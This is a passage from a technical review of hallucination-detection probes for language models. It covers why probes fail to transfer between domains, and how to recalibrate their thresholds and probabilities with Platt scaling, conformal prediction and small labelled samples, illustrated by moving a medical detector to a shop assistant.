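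A single probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the seven separate probes, and so did the plain sum of the separate probes. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But directions interfere only when they point in opposing ways. In the round-cloud illustration, the sum of seven orthogonal directions has a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with each of them, and the AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.65. The drop in the experiment was much smaller, which suggests either that the directions partly agree or that each task's answers vary little along the other tasks' directions.

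They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that they clustered mainly by task, and less by whether the answer was right or wrong. They think this clustering is probably why the transfers failed. The direction from right to wrong answers must also differ between clusters, because separation alone would shift all of a cluster's scores by the same amount.

### The case for a shared direction

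A year earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by training on far more data. They assembled 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers covering 17 tasks, then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the eight from the other three. One training task was to turn a structured record into text, with some attributes swapped for false ones, which is close to a shop assistant misdescribing a product. They trained their probes on the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat instead of whole hidden states. The table gives the average accuracy of their logistic-regression probe, where guessing would give 50%.

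| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54.4% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The same eight | 69.2% |
| All datasets, including examples from the eight | The same eight | 79.1% |

Training on a wide range of other datasets, with no examples from the target datasets, closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between the TruthfulQA probe and the probe whose training included the target datasets. Adding more tasks generally raised the accuracy, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

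Liu and colleagues think a probe trained on one dataset picks up features that happen to accompany errors there, and that training on varied datasets makes those features useless. However, GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for many of the datasets, including TriviaQA, which was in the test set, so some of what transferred may be GPT-4's writing style. The result may also differ from Azizian and colleagues' because a common direction is easier to find with 41 datasets than with six, or because wrong answers written for a dataset are easier to recognise than a model's own mistakes.

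#### A direction that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a specific reason why some probes fail. They gave models simple true and false statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", together with negated versions. They then approximated each hidden state as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The other vector, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

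The step from false to true is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these two steps is zero, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements will be no better than chance on negated ones. If they are still perpendicular but t_P is twice as long as t_G, the cosine is −0.6, which gives an AUROC of 0.28 in the illustration above.

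A shop assistant often has to say that a charger doesn't fit or that a jacket isn't waterproof. If the correct options in the medical training data are mostly affirmative, the probe may have learned a mixture of the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, and could give these denials high hallucination scores even when they are true.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the general direction t_G from five topics and tested it on the sixth. The AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, which suggests that a change of topic need not rotate the separating direction. However, the statements were short, had obvious truth values and mostly followed fixed templates, so the test provides little evidence about long replies.

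#### Later findings

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements at every layer. From layer 4 the probes were nearly perfect on these statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers they classified both kinds correctly. A company that chooses a layer only by its performance on medical answers could therefore pick one where transfer fails, even though a later layer performs just as well on those answers.

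Ying and colleagues have since shown that one model can contain both general and domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on several kinds of truth and lying together, recorded its direction, removed that direction from the hidden states and trained again. Repeating this gave several directions that worked across all the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained a new probe on each domain separately. These probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

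A probe trained on one domain can therefore mix a general direction with one specific to that domain, and nothing in the training data favors the general part. This explains how Azizian and colleagues could find poor transfer while Liu and colleagues found a direction that partly worked on new tasks. Ying and colleagues' evidence is strongest for statements that a model reads, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of their true and false claims and the model being studied read them in the same short prompt. Nobody has yet shown the same structure in the errors that models make when answering medical and shopping questions.

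Further training can also move the directions. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74, but in the chat version they reached only 0.59. But when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to judge truthfulness, their existing probe's accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. If the shop assistant is a fine-tuned copy of the medical one, the company can't assume that the old direction still applies.

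### Five explanations

Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that directions differ between domains because models store knowledge of different subjects in different neurons, use different reasoning circuits, or differ in how their confidence relates to their errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that datasets contain different types of hallucination, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to incidental features. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they predict different patterns of transfer.

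| Explanation | Transfer should fail when | Transfer should work when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in different neurons | the subject changes, even if the task stays the same | the subject stays the same |
| Different reasoning circuits | the questions need another kind of reasoning | the reasoning is the same in a new subject |
| Domain-specific confidence | the model is unsure when wrong in one domain and sure when wrong in the other | uncertainty accompanies errors in both |
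| Different types of hallucination | the kind of error changes | the kind of error stays the same |
| Incidental features | the wording, layout or source of the wrong answers changes | these stay the same, even in a new subject |

The explanation that different domains store their knowledge in different neurons fits the evidence worst. Bürger and colleagues' direction worked on new topics, the two halves of TruthfulQA had similar directions despite covering different categories, and Mishra and colleagues' medical probe did almost as well on unfamiliar specialties. Vaddi and Vaddi's own experiment doesn't support it either. If the neurons they selected stored a domain's knowledge, switching them off should have changed how often the model was wrong in that domain, but it made almost no difference.

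The separating direction may differ because models use **different reasoning circuits** in different domains. Vaddi and Vaddi favour this explanation for the good transfer between law and science, but both of those benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the shared format could also explain it. In Azizian and colleagues' results, the arithmetic probes differed from those for general knowledge, as the explanation predicts. The biomedical probe also differed from the general-knowledge probes, which fits less well because biomedical questions often require a model to recall a fact, as trivia does. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared the directions for TruthfulQA and two multiple-choice science benchmarks, one on school science and one on biology. In five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, so similar reasoning and a shared format were not enough to align the two science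 directions, at least by the plain cosine.

The separating direction may differ because the model's confidence differs between domains. Vaddi and Vaddi doubt this explanation because they expect a difference in confidence to weaken a probe, not reverse it. A probe could still reverse if the model hesitates over its errors in one domain and repeats popular myths with full confidence in another. If confidence is the cause, detectors based on uncertainty should fail in the same places as probes. In Vathul and colleagues' test on biomedical questions, the uncertainty detector lost far less performance than the hidden-state probe. Changes in confidence therefore can't explain most of the probe's loss there, though the test covered only one small model.

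**Different types of hallucination.** Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of hallucination, because the directions are similar within TruthfulQA but nearly orthogonal between datasets. But the two halves of TruthfulQA share their writers, style and labelling rule as well as their type of error, so incidental features predict the same contrast. Neither explanation fits their other figures well. The two conversation datasets have an average cosine of 0.087 with each other, lower than the 0.125 and 0.138 that TruthfulQA has with them. Yet two sets of conversations should have more in common with each other, in both layout and type of error, than with a list of popular misconceptions.

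**Incidental features.** A shared template can help a probe transfer between domains, and *Rift* (2026) is an extreme example. Its probes were trained on a model's honest answers and instructed lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and each had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. There were only 12 facts per subject, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned the template instead of deception. A probe that relies on the template would fail when the template changes.

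Lee and colleagues reply that their signal is real. Removing the effect of answer length changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When they pushed Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along the mean-shift direction, its truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell, and it rose when they removed the direction. But they found the direction on the same benchmark, where true answers tend to be long and hedged, so a direction that encodes confident style could have had the same effect. Steering with a direction found on another dataset would be a better test.

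Incidental features probably account for much of the probes' failure to transfer between datasets of supplied answers. They explain less of Azizian and colleagues' results, because there the models generated the wrong answers themselves. Those answers still ranged from a single name to a worked calculation, so a probe could have learned features of their length or format.

The matched medical and shop datasets from the previous section could help separate these explanations if annotators also recorded each answer's kind of error (a wrong value or an invented detail) and the reasoning it required (looking up one fact or comparing several). The company could then train a probe on one combination of domain, error and reasoning and test it on the others. If a probe trained on wrong doses also caught wrong battery lives but missed invented certifications, that would suggest the type of error was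 the cause. If it missed the wrong battery lives too, subject matter would be the more likely cause, provided that the model was still uncertain when it made errors.

Incidental features such as style need a separate test, because matched datasets may share them. The company could rewrite each answer in a different style, check that the facts are unchanged, and run both versions through the model. The original labels apply to both versions, so no new labels are needed. If true answers score much higher when full sentences are rewritten as curt ones, the probe is responding to style, and some of its apparent accuracy on medical answers may also come from style.

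## Setting thresholds and probabilities for each domain

A detector that still ranks shop answers well can flag the wrong ones if its threshold and probabilities come from medical data. This happens when all of a domain's scores move up or down together (a score offset) or when the base rate of hallucinations changes. The company can correct for both without retraining the probe, but no threshold will help if the separating direction has changed.

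### How an offset changes the false-alarm rate

Suppose the probe's raw scores on medical answers, before the function σ turns them into probabilities, follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Correct answers average 0 and hallucinated answers average 1.4, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. The company puts its threshold halfway between these averages, at 0.7.

Now suppose every shop answer scores 1 higher, whether it is right or wrong, perhaps because the probe also responds to product names. The order of the shop answers doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.84, but the old threshold is in the wrong place.

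| Domain | AUROC | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.84 | 24% | 76% |
| Shop, all scores 1 higher | 0.84 | 62% | 96% |
| Shop, all scores 1 lower | 0.84 | 4% | 38% |

A downward offset is harder to notice because the staff who check flagged replies see few false alarms, even though 62% of the hallucinations reach customers. In both cases, moving the threshold by the size of the offset restores the original rates.

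Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* when they tested Qwen3Guard outside its usual domain. Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a classifier that looks for harmful content, and they used it to look for breaches of regulations, such as keeping personal data for too long. It ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but at its built-in threshold it caught only 8% of the breaches, while flagging 0.2% of the compliant cases.

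Sadhu and colleagues also built a probe and concluded that its direction could be reused on new datasets but its threshold couldn't. They report false-alarm rates of 77% to 94% when a fixed threshold is used across domains with the aim of catching 95% of breaches. Weak ranking may explain much of this, because the probe's AUROC averaged only 0.728 on datasets it hadn't seen. If the scores followed normal distributions like those above, a detector with that AUROC would flag about 78% of compliant cases even with the ideal threshold for catching 95% of breaches.

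### How the base rate changes what a flag means

Now suppose there is no offset, so the detector flags 24% of correct answers and catches 76% of hallucinations in both domains. Only the base rate of hallucinations differs, at 30% in medicine and 5% in e-commerce. The table gives the results for 1,000 answers in each domain.

| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
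|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 227 of 300 | 169 of 700 | 57% |
| 5% | 38 of 50 | 230 of 950 | 14% |

Base rates can differ this much even within medicine. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on medical questions and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hallucinated 21% of its answers and PMC-LLaMA-7B 57%. With the detector in this example, 45% of flags would be right for the first model and 81% for the second.

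A higher threshold makes each flag more reliable, but the detector misses more hallucinations. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, this detector would need a threshold of about 2.4 for half of its flags to be right, and it would catch only 16% of the hallucinations. Catching more at the same precision would require a detector that better separates hallucinated answers from correct ones.

The probability of hallucination at a given score also depends on the base rate. In this example, the odds that an answer with score s is hallucinated are the base-rate odds times e^(1.4s − 0.98), which is how many times as common that score is among hallucinated answers as among correct ones. A score of 2 therefore means a 73% chance of hallucination in medicine and 25% in the shop. If the shop's scores were also shifted up by 1, the chance there would be only 7%.

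Platt scaling can correct both changes. It turns a score s into a probability with the curve p = σ(as + b), where a is 1.4 in both domains and b is −1.83 for medicine and −5.32 for the shop with the offset. The company would have to re-estimate only b, so it would need fewer labels than for a new probe. If the shop's scores were also more spread out, a would change too.

Once the probabilities are right, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hallucination is four times as bad as having to check a reply, then any reply with a hallucination probability above 25% is worth checking. This threshold is a raw score of 0.52 in medicine, 2.02 in the shop without an offset and 3.02 with it. The ratio will probably differ between the two domains as well, since a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong battery life.

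The company can't work out the right correction from the number of flags alone. With the upward offset and a base rate of 5%, the old threshold would flag 63% of shop replies. Someone who assumed no offset would conclude from that figure that 76% of the replies were hallucinated. The company could distinguish an offset from a higher base rate by measuring the share of labelled correct answers that the detector flags, because that share rises with the offset and doesn't depend on the base rate.

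### When scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) reports large offsets between subject areas. The paper studies three statistics that need no training and are computed while a language model reads an answer. For an answer of m tokens at one layer, let H be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states, and let λ₁ to λₘ be the eigenvalues of HHᵀ, which describe how widely the hidden states spread in different directions.

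- The **hidden score** is (1/m) Σ log λᵢ. It measures the volume that the hidden states span, and is larger when they are more diffuse.
- The **matrix entropy** is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It is high when the spread is even across many directions.
- The **attention score** uses the share of its attention that each token pays to itself. It is the average of the logarithm of that share over all tokens and all of the layer's attention heads.

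The test questions came from three domains: 400 multiplications, 70 questions about the year of a historical event and 80 about how often a word appears in a list. The inputs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were sentences such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", with either the right number or a wrong one. The errors came in three sizes, and the table gives AUROCs for the largest, which were 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.

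| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The hidden score separates correct from wrong multiplication answers well, but it is almost useless on the mixture. Yeats and colleagues explain in their slides that the differences between domains are larger than those between correct and wrong answers. If history answers have much higher scores than multiplication answers, a correct date will score higher than a wrong product.

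A rough calculation supports this explanation. The mixed set contains 70 to 80 questions from each domain, so in about a third of the pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, both answers come from the same domain. Suppose that in the other two-thirds, the domain alone determines which answer scores higher. The wrong answer then scores higher in half of those pairs, and the expected AUROCs for the mixture are 0.57, 0.56 and 0.58. The measured values are 0.57, 0.56 and 0.60.

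Pooling raised the AUROC of the RAGTruth detectors in Dubanowska and colleagues' tests, because the task with the highest scores also had the most hallucinations. It lowered the AUROC in Yeats and colleagues' data, where knowing the domain doesn't help to find errors, so the score offsets between domains are only noise. A pooled AUROC can therefore be higher or lower than the AUROC within one domain.

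The best layer also changed with the domain. For multiplication it was one of the last two of the model's 32 layers, but for the largest errors in history and counting it was near the middle. Yeats and colleagues report each AUROC at the layer where it was highest, which inflates the results, especially in the small domains. Even at a single layer, random scores would give an AUROC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of samples with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers.

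A statistic can even reverse direction from one kind of error to another. On the mixed set, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.03 and matrix entropy 1.00 for responses that gave several contradictory answers before ending on the right one. A threshold on the hidden score that catches wrong numbers would pass these responses as correct.

### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

Yeats and colleagues remove the offsets with perturbation normalisation, which compares each answer with slightly different versions of itself and needs no labels.

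1. Find the tokens that state the answer, such as the number at the end of the sentence.
2. Make k copies of the response with a different answer in each. Yeats and colleagues made six, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number.
3. Run the original and the copies through the model and compute the same statistic f for each.
4. Calculate f* = (f − μ)/s, where f is the original's value, μ is the mean of the copies' values and s is their standard deviation.

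Their slides illustrate this with 4 × 3. The correct answer, 12, is compared with three wrong answers, 13, 9 and 15, so it should stand out with an unusually low score. A wrong answer, 11, is compared with 12, 8 and 14. Most of these are also wrong, so 11 shouldn't stand out in the same way.

An offset adds the same amount to f and μ, so it cancels out of f − μ. If a domain's scores are also twice as spread out, f − μ and s both double, so f* stays the same.

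On the mixture of domains, the normalised scores were much better at detecting even the smallest errors.

| Statistic | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Attention score | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Removing the offsets between domains can't account for the whole gain. For errors of this size, the hidden score's AUROC was only 0.88 on multiplication alone and 0.51 on counting alone, so correcting only for these offsets would have left the mixture well below 0.96. The comparison also removes differences between questions within a domain, such as the effect of a longer word list, which Yeats and colleagues confirm in their appendix.

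The size of the test errors may have helped too. The smallest counting errors were off by exactly 1, so one of the six copies always restored the right answer. If a shop assistant says a battery lasts 20 hours when the record lists 12, none of those six changes would correct the number.

The model has to read seven versions of an answer instead of one. This takes less compute than writing seven answers, since the model can process existing text in one pass. Still, a reply with five checkable claims would need up to 30 extra passes. Real replies also lack a fixed template, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using a second language model to find the words to change.

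Many shop answers would be hard to alter in this way. A price or a weight has many plausible alternatives, but "yes, it's waterproof" has only one. With only one altered copy, the standard deviation s is zero, so the formula doesn't work. The method also relies on the model giving the right answer a higher probability than the altered ones. If neither the prompt nor the model's weights contain the battery life, the model will rate 12 hours as no more or less likely than 13.

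In principle, the company could use its probe's score as f, but Yeats and colleagues tested only these three statistics, on one model and with numerical answers that the model had not written. If the medical assistant and the shop assistant are separate products, the company always knows which domain an answer comes from, so it could set a separate threshold for each. This would be simpler and would not add to the cost of each reply.

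### Testing calibration in each domain

To check whether a detector's probabilities are accurate, the company needs labelled answers from the domain where it will use the detector. The usual method is a reliability diagram, which groups the answers by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of hallucinated answers in each group against the group's average score. If the probabilities are accurate, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the detector overstates the risk.

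Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |y_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, y_b is the share of hallucinated answers in the group, and p_b is the group's average score. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual answers, where p is the answer's score and y is 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better for both metrics.

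The five answers in the first section, with their original, halved and stretched scores, show how these measures differ.

| Measure | Original | Halved | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| ECE, grouping the top three and the bottom two | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| ECE, grouping scores above and below 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The original scores have a better Brier score than the halved scores. ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With a boundary at 0.5, it is slightly better for the halved scores, because they all fall into one group, where their errors partly cancel. Five answers are far too few for a real test, but the same problem affects any group that contains very different answers.

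A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. If 30% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that gives every answer a score of 0.30 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score avoids this problem because it depends on both calibration and how well the detector separates hallucinated answers from correct ones.

The results in *HalluScan* come close to this extreme. The benchmark tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models.

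| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment model | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval and verification | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy had by far the best calibration but ranked answers barely better than chance. The agreement-based method ranked them better, but its scores were far too low. Most lay between 0.05 and 0.20, where 39% to 69% of the answers were hallucinated. This isn't surprising, since the score measures how much five answers disagree and nobody had fitted it to the frequency of errors. Platt scaling could correct most of this mismatch, but no rescaling would make semantic entropy rank well.

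The figure for semantic entropy also depends on a correction made using the labels. The original scores were slightly higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones, so *HalluScan* replaced each score s with 1 − s, and did the same for the judge and the retrieval method. This reversal affects calibration, despite the benchmark's claim that it doesn't, because changing a score from 0.1 to 0.9 changes how well it works as a probability.

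Calibration needs to be tested separately in each domain because opposite errors can cancel out when domains are pooled. If a detector gives every answer a score of 0.30, and two domains of equal size have hallucination rates of 10% and 50%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero for the two domains together but 0.20 for each alone. Rathmayr and colleagues found a smaller gap with their probes, which had an ECE of 0.073 to 0.088 on all of RAGTruth but up to 0.121 on a single task.

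Their best probe shows that a threshold can look right overall but fail on part of the data. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 on the whole test set was 0.763, within 0.006 of the best that any threshold could achieve. On answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the two models that rarely hallucinated, F1 fell to about 0.40. If precision and recall were equal on the full set, the lower base rate of hallucinations alone would reduce F1 to about 0.52. The rest of the drop must come from weaker ranking or a score offset. The probe did rank these answers less well, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824, compared with 0.894 overall.

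The probe's probabilities also depend on how Rathmayr and colleagues trained it. They weighted the training examples so that hallucinated and correct answers counted equally, a common choice when one class is rarer. This weighting produces scores suited to a base rate of 50%. If nothing else changed, a score of 0.5 would mean a 35% chance of hallucination on the full test set and about a 10% chance on GPT-4's answers. The company should check whether its training software used such weights before it treats any score as a probability.

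### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming a particular distribution of scores. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) uses it to guarantee that a detector catches at least 95% of hallucinations.

1. Collect n hallucinated answers that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
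3. Multiply n + 1 by the share of hallucinations that the detector may miss, here 5%, and round down to get k.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any answer that scores at least as high.

With 99 hallucinated answers, k is 5. A new hallucinated answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the fifth-lowest. With fewer than 19 answers, k is zero, and the only threshold that meets the guarantee flags everything. Sinha rounds up in step 3, which can slightly lower the guaranteed rate. The difference is negligible with the roughly 600 answers in the two largest calibration sets, but with 25 answers the rate would fall to 92%.

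The guarantee covers only one kind of mistake. Sinha applied the method to a score that combines sentence embeddings, an entailment model and word similarity, and set a separate threshold for each dataset.

| Dataset | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
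| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector met or nearly met its target everywhere, but on HaluEval it did so by flagging every correct answer. When Sinha had GPT-4o-mini judge HaluEval's answers, it flagged only 7% of the correct ones but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the original detector would still flag about 78% of correct answers if its threshold were set to catch the same 67%. The 50% for WikiBio is based on very few correct answers, since 92% of its 238 texts were hallucinated.

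To limit false alarms instead, the company can apply the same steps to correct answers, counting down from the highest score. With 99 correct answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score.

#### Why the guarantee lapses in a new domain

The ranking argument works only if the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. A random sample of last month's shop replies may be close to exchangeable with this month's. Medical and shop answers are not exchangeable if one group tends to score higher.

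In the earlier illustration, a threshold of about 1.64 limits false alarms to 5% in medicine. If the shop's scores are 1 higher, the same threshold flags 26% of its correct answers. Sinha's thresholds ranged from 0.474 on Natural Questions to 0.060 on HaluEval. If scores are normally distributed with the published means and standard deviations, the Natural Questions threshold would catch only about 16% of HaluEval's hallucinations instead of 95%.

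In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the conformal guarantee on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They set a threshold for which answer options a model should keep so that the correct one would be among them 90% of the time. They calibrated the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 models. Every model had pairs where it kept the correct option well below 90% of the time, and several models fell below 90% in more than half of the pairs.

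As a remedy, they use unlabelled questions from the new domain to train a classifier that tells the two domains' questions apart, then give more weight to calibration questions that resemble those from the new domain. They also add some weight to an infinitely high score, which makes the threshold more cautious when few calibration questions are relevant. The method raised median coverage for every model, but it also kept more options.

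The method has less usable calibration data when two domains barely overlap. Lin and colleagues measure the overlap with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each calibration question. They prove that the infinite score gets at least 1/(effective size + 1) of the total weight. If the effective size is below 9, that share exceeds 10%, so for a 90% target the threshold is infinite and the model has to keep every option. A classifier could easily tell questions about doses from questions about chargers, so most of the weight might fall on a handful of medical questions.

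The remedy also assumes that similar questions get similar scores in both domains. If the shop assistant's prompt layout raises every score, weighting the questions won't reveal the increase.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adapts conformal thresholds to changes in the mix of subpopulations and tests them on hallucination detection. Standard conformal thresholds caught roughly the intended share of hallucinations on average, but the share caught varied more between mixes than it did with the adapted method. This method could help a shop whose questions shift from electronics to clothing before winter, as long as its calibration data includes both.

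### How many labels a threshold needs

The safest way to restore the guarantee is to calibrate on labelled shop answers. The number of labels needed depends on how precisely the company wants to know the error rates. If a threshold flags 5 of 100 correct answers, the observed false-alarm rate is 5%, but the true rate could be twice as high. The table uses the Wilson interval, as Sinha did for false-alarm rates.

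| Correct answers labelled | False alarms | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |

A conformal threshold has the same uncertainty. Its 5% guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With 99 correct answers, the threshold from one sample could have an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

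If only 5% of replies contain hallucinations, the company would have to label about 500 random replies to find 25 hallucinated ones. If the detector caught 19 of them, the 95% interval for its true catch rate would run from 57% to 89%. The other 475 replies would give a fairly precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, so the company might first set the threshold using that rate, then refine the threshold as it finds more hallucinations.

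A very small sample can still correct a badly misplaced threshold. Sadhu and colleagues reset the thresholds of several detectors in each of 20 regulatory domains, using either ten labelled pairs, each containing one compliant case and one breach, or all the available calibration data. The table gives the average F1.

| Detector | Original threshold | Ten pairs | All calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
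| Qwen3Guard | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| General language model as judge | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| Sadhu and colleagues' probe | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 |

Ten pairs gave Qwen3Guard most of the improvement it could get from a new threshold. But they made the judge and the probe worse, because their original thresholds were already good and ten pairs weren't enough to find better ones. The company should therefore test the old threshold on the new labels before replacing it. Half of the cases in this test were breaches, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. Llama Guard 3 scored below that even with all the data, and its AUROC of 0.749 suggests that poor ranking is part of the problem.

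The labelled replies should be a random sample of everything the assistant writes. If staff label only the replies that the detector flags, they can measure how many flags are right, but not how many hallucinations the detector misses. Twenty replies about the same pair of headphones also provide less information than twenty about different products, because the detector is likely to be right about most of them or wrong about most of them. The intervals above are calculated for independent replies and would be too narrow for a sample with many replies about the same product.

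## Adapting the detector, with and without new labels

If the medical probe ranks shop replies about as well as a probe trained on shop replies would, the company can keep it and just recalibrate it. Otherwise, the company has to refit the probe with shop labels, switch to a detector that transfers better, or check replies some other way.

If the medical probe is only slightly less accurate than one trained on shop text, refitting it may not improve it enough to justify collecting thousands of new labels. Labels also won't help with claims about stock or prices that aren't in the prompt. The company has to check those claims against the catalogue.

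### What 500 target labels achieve

Lee and colleagues moved probes for Mistral-7B between three datasets of supplied answers and adapted the probes with 500 labelled examples from each new dataset. The bold AUROCs in this table are for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Source ↓ / target → | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | **0.926** | 0.746 | 0.679 |
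| HaluEval | 0.694 | **0.936** | 0.641 |
| FaithDial | 0.716 | 0.742 | **0.931** |

The adapted probes average 0.703, compared with 0.931 for the probes in bold, so their advantage over chance (0.5) is only 47% as large. Lee and colleagues describe this as rapid recovery, which seems generous because the average is still closer to chance than to 1.

The comparison omits a new probe trained only on the 500 target examples. If that probe scored above 0.70, the source data would be hurting performance, and the company would do better to train a new probe than to adapt its medical one.

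A rough calculation suggests this is possible. In the earlier illustration with two round clouds of hidden states, suppose the company estimates the mean-shift direction from N labelled answers, half of them hallucinated. Noise in the two averages turns the estimated direction away from the true one. The cosine between the two directions is about d/√(d² + 4m/N), where d is the distance between the clouds in standard deviations and m is the number of dimensions in which the hidden states vary.

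With d = 1.4 and 200 dimensions, 100 labels would give an AUROC of about 0.67, 500 labels 0.77 and 2,000 labels 0.82. The true direction would give 0.84. If the hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, 500 labels would give 0.59. Real hidden states are probably closer to the 200-dimension case, since Ying and colleagues found most of the variance in fewer than 200 dimensions, though in a different model.

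Lee and colleagues don't explain how they combined the old and new examples. For each target, the source whose mean-shift direction was closer to the target's gave the higher score after adaptation, which suggests that the source data still influenced the probe. The company should therefore try several mixtures, including one with no medical data, and choose among them by cross-validation on its shop labels.

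#### Choosing a simpler probe when labels are scarce

A probe with fewer parameters works better with very few labels. Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression on the whole hidden state with partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which first reduces the hidden state to a few numbers that vary with the labels. The first of these numbers is the hidden state's position along the mean-shift direction.

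With up to 200 training examples, a PLS-DA probe with three numbers ranked answers better than the full probe, which is logistic regression on the whole hidden state. From 500 examples, the full probe ranked them better. The full probe has about 4,000 weights, which can fit the many accidental patterns in a small sample.

The simpler probe performs nearly as well even when labels are plentiful. With the full training sets, a five-number version averaged 0.941, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression at the best layer. A company with 150 labelled replies could therefore start with PLS-DA and switch later.

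Two other choices in the same experiments can save labels:

- **The layer.** A probe at the middle layer averaged 0.941, only 0.011 below the best layer. The company can use the middle layer at first and keep its labels for training the probe.
- **The penalty on large weights.** On instruction-tuned models, a much stronger L2 penalty than usual raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. It limits how closely the probe can fit accidental patterns.

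All of these results are for supplied answers. Labels for shop replies are also harder to collect, because most replies are correct. If Lee and colleagues' 500 examples were evenly split, 250 were hallucinated. At a base rate of 5%, the company would have to label about 5,000 random replies to find that many.

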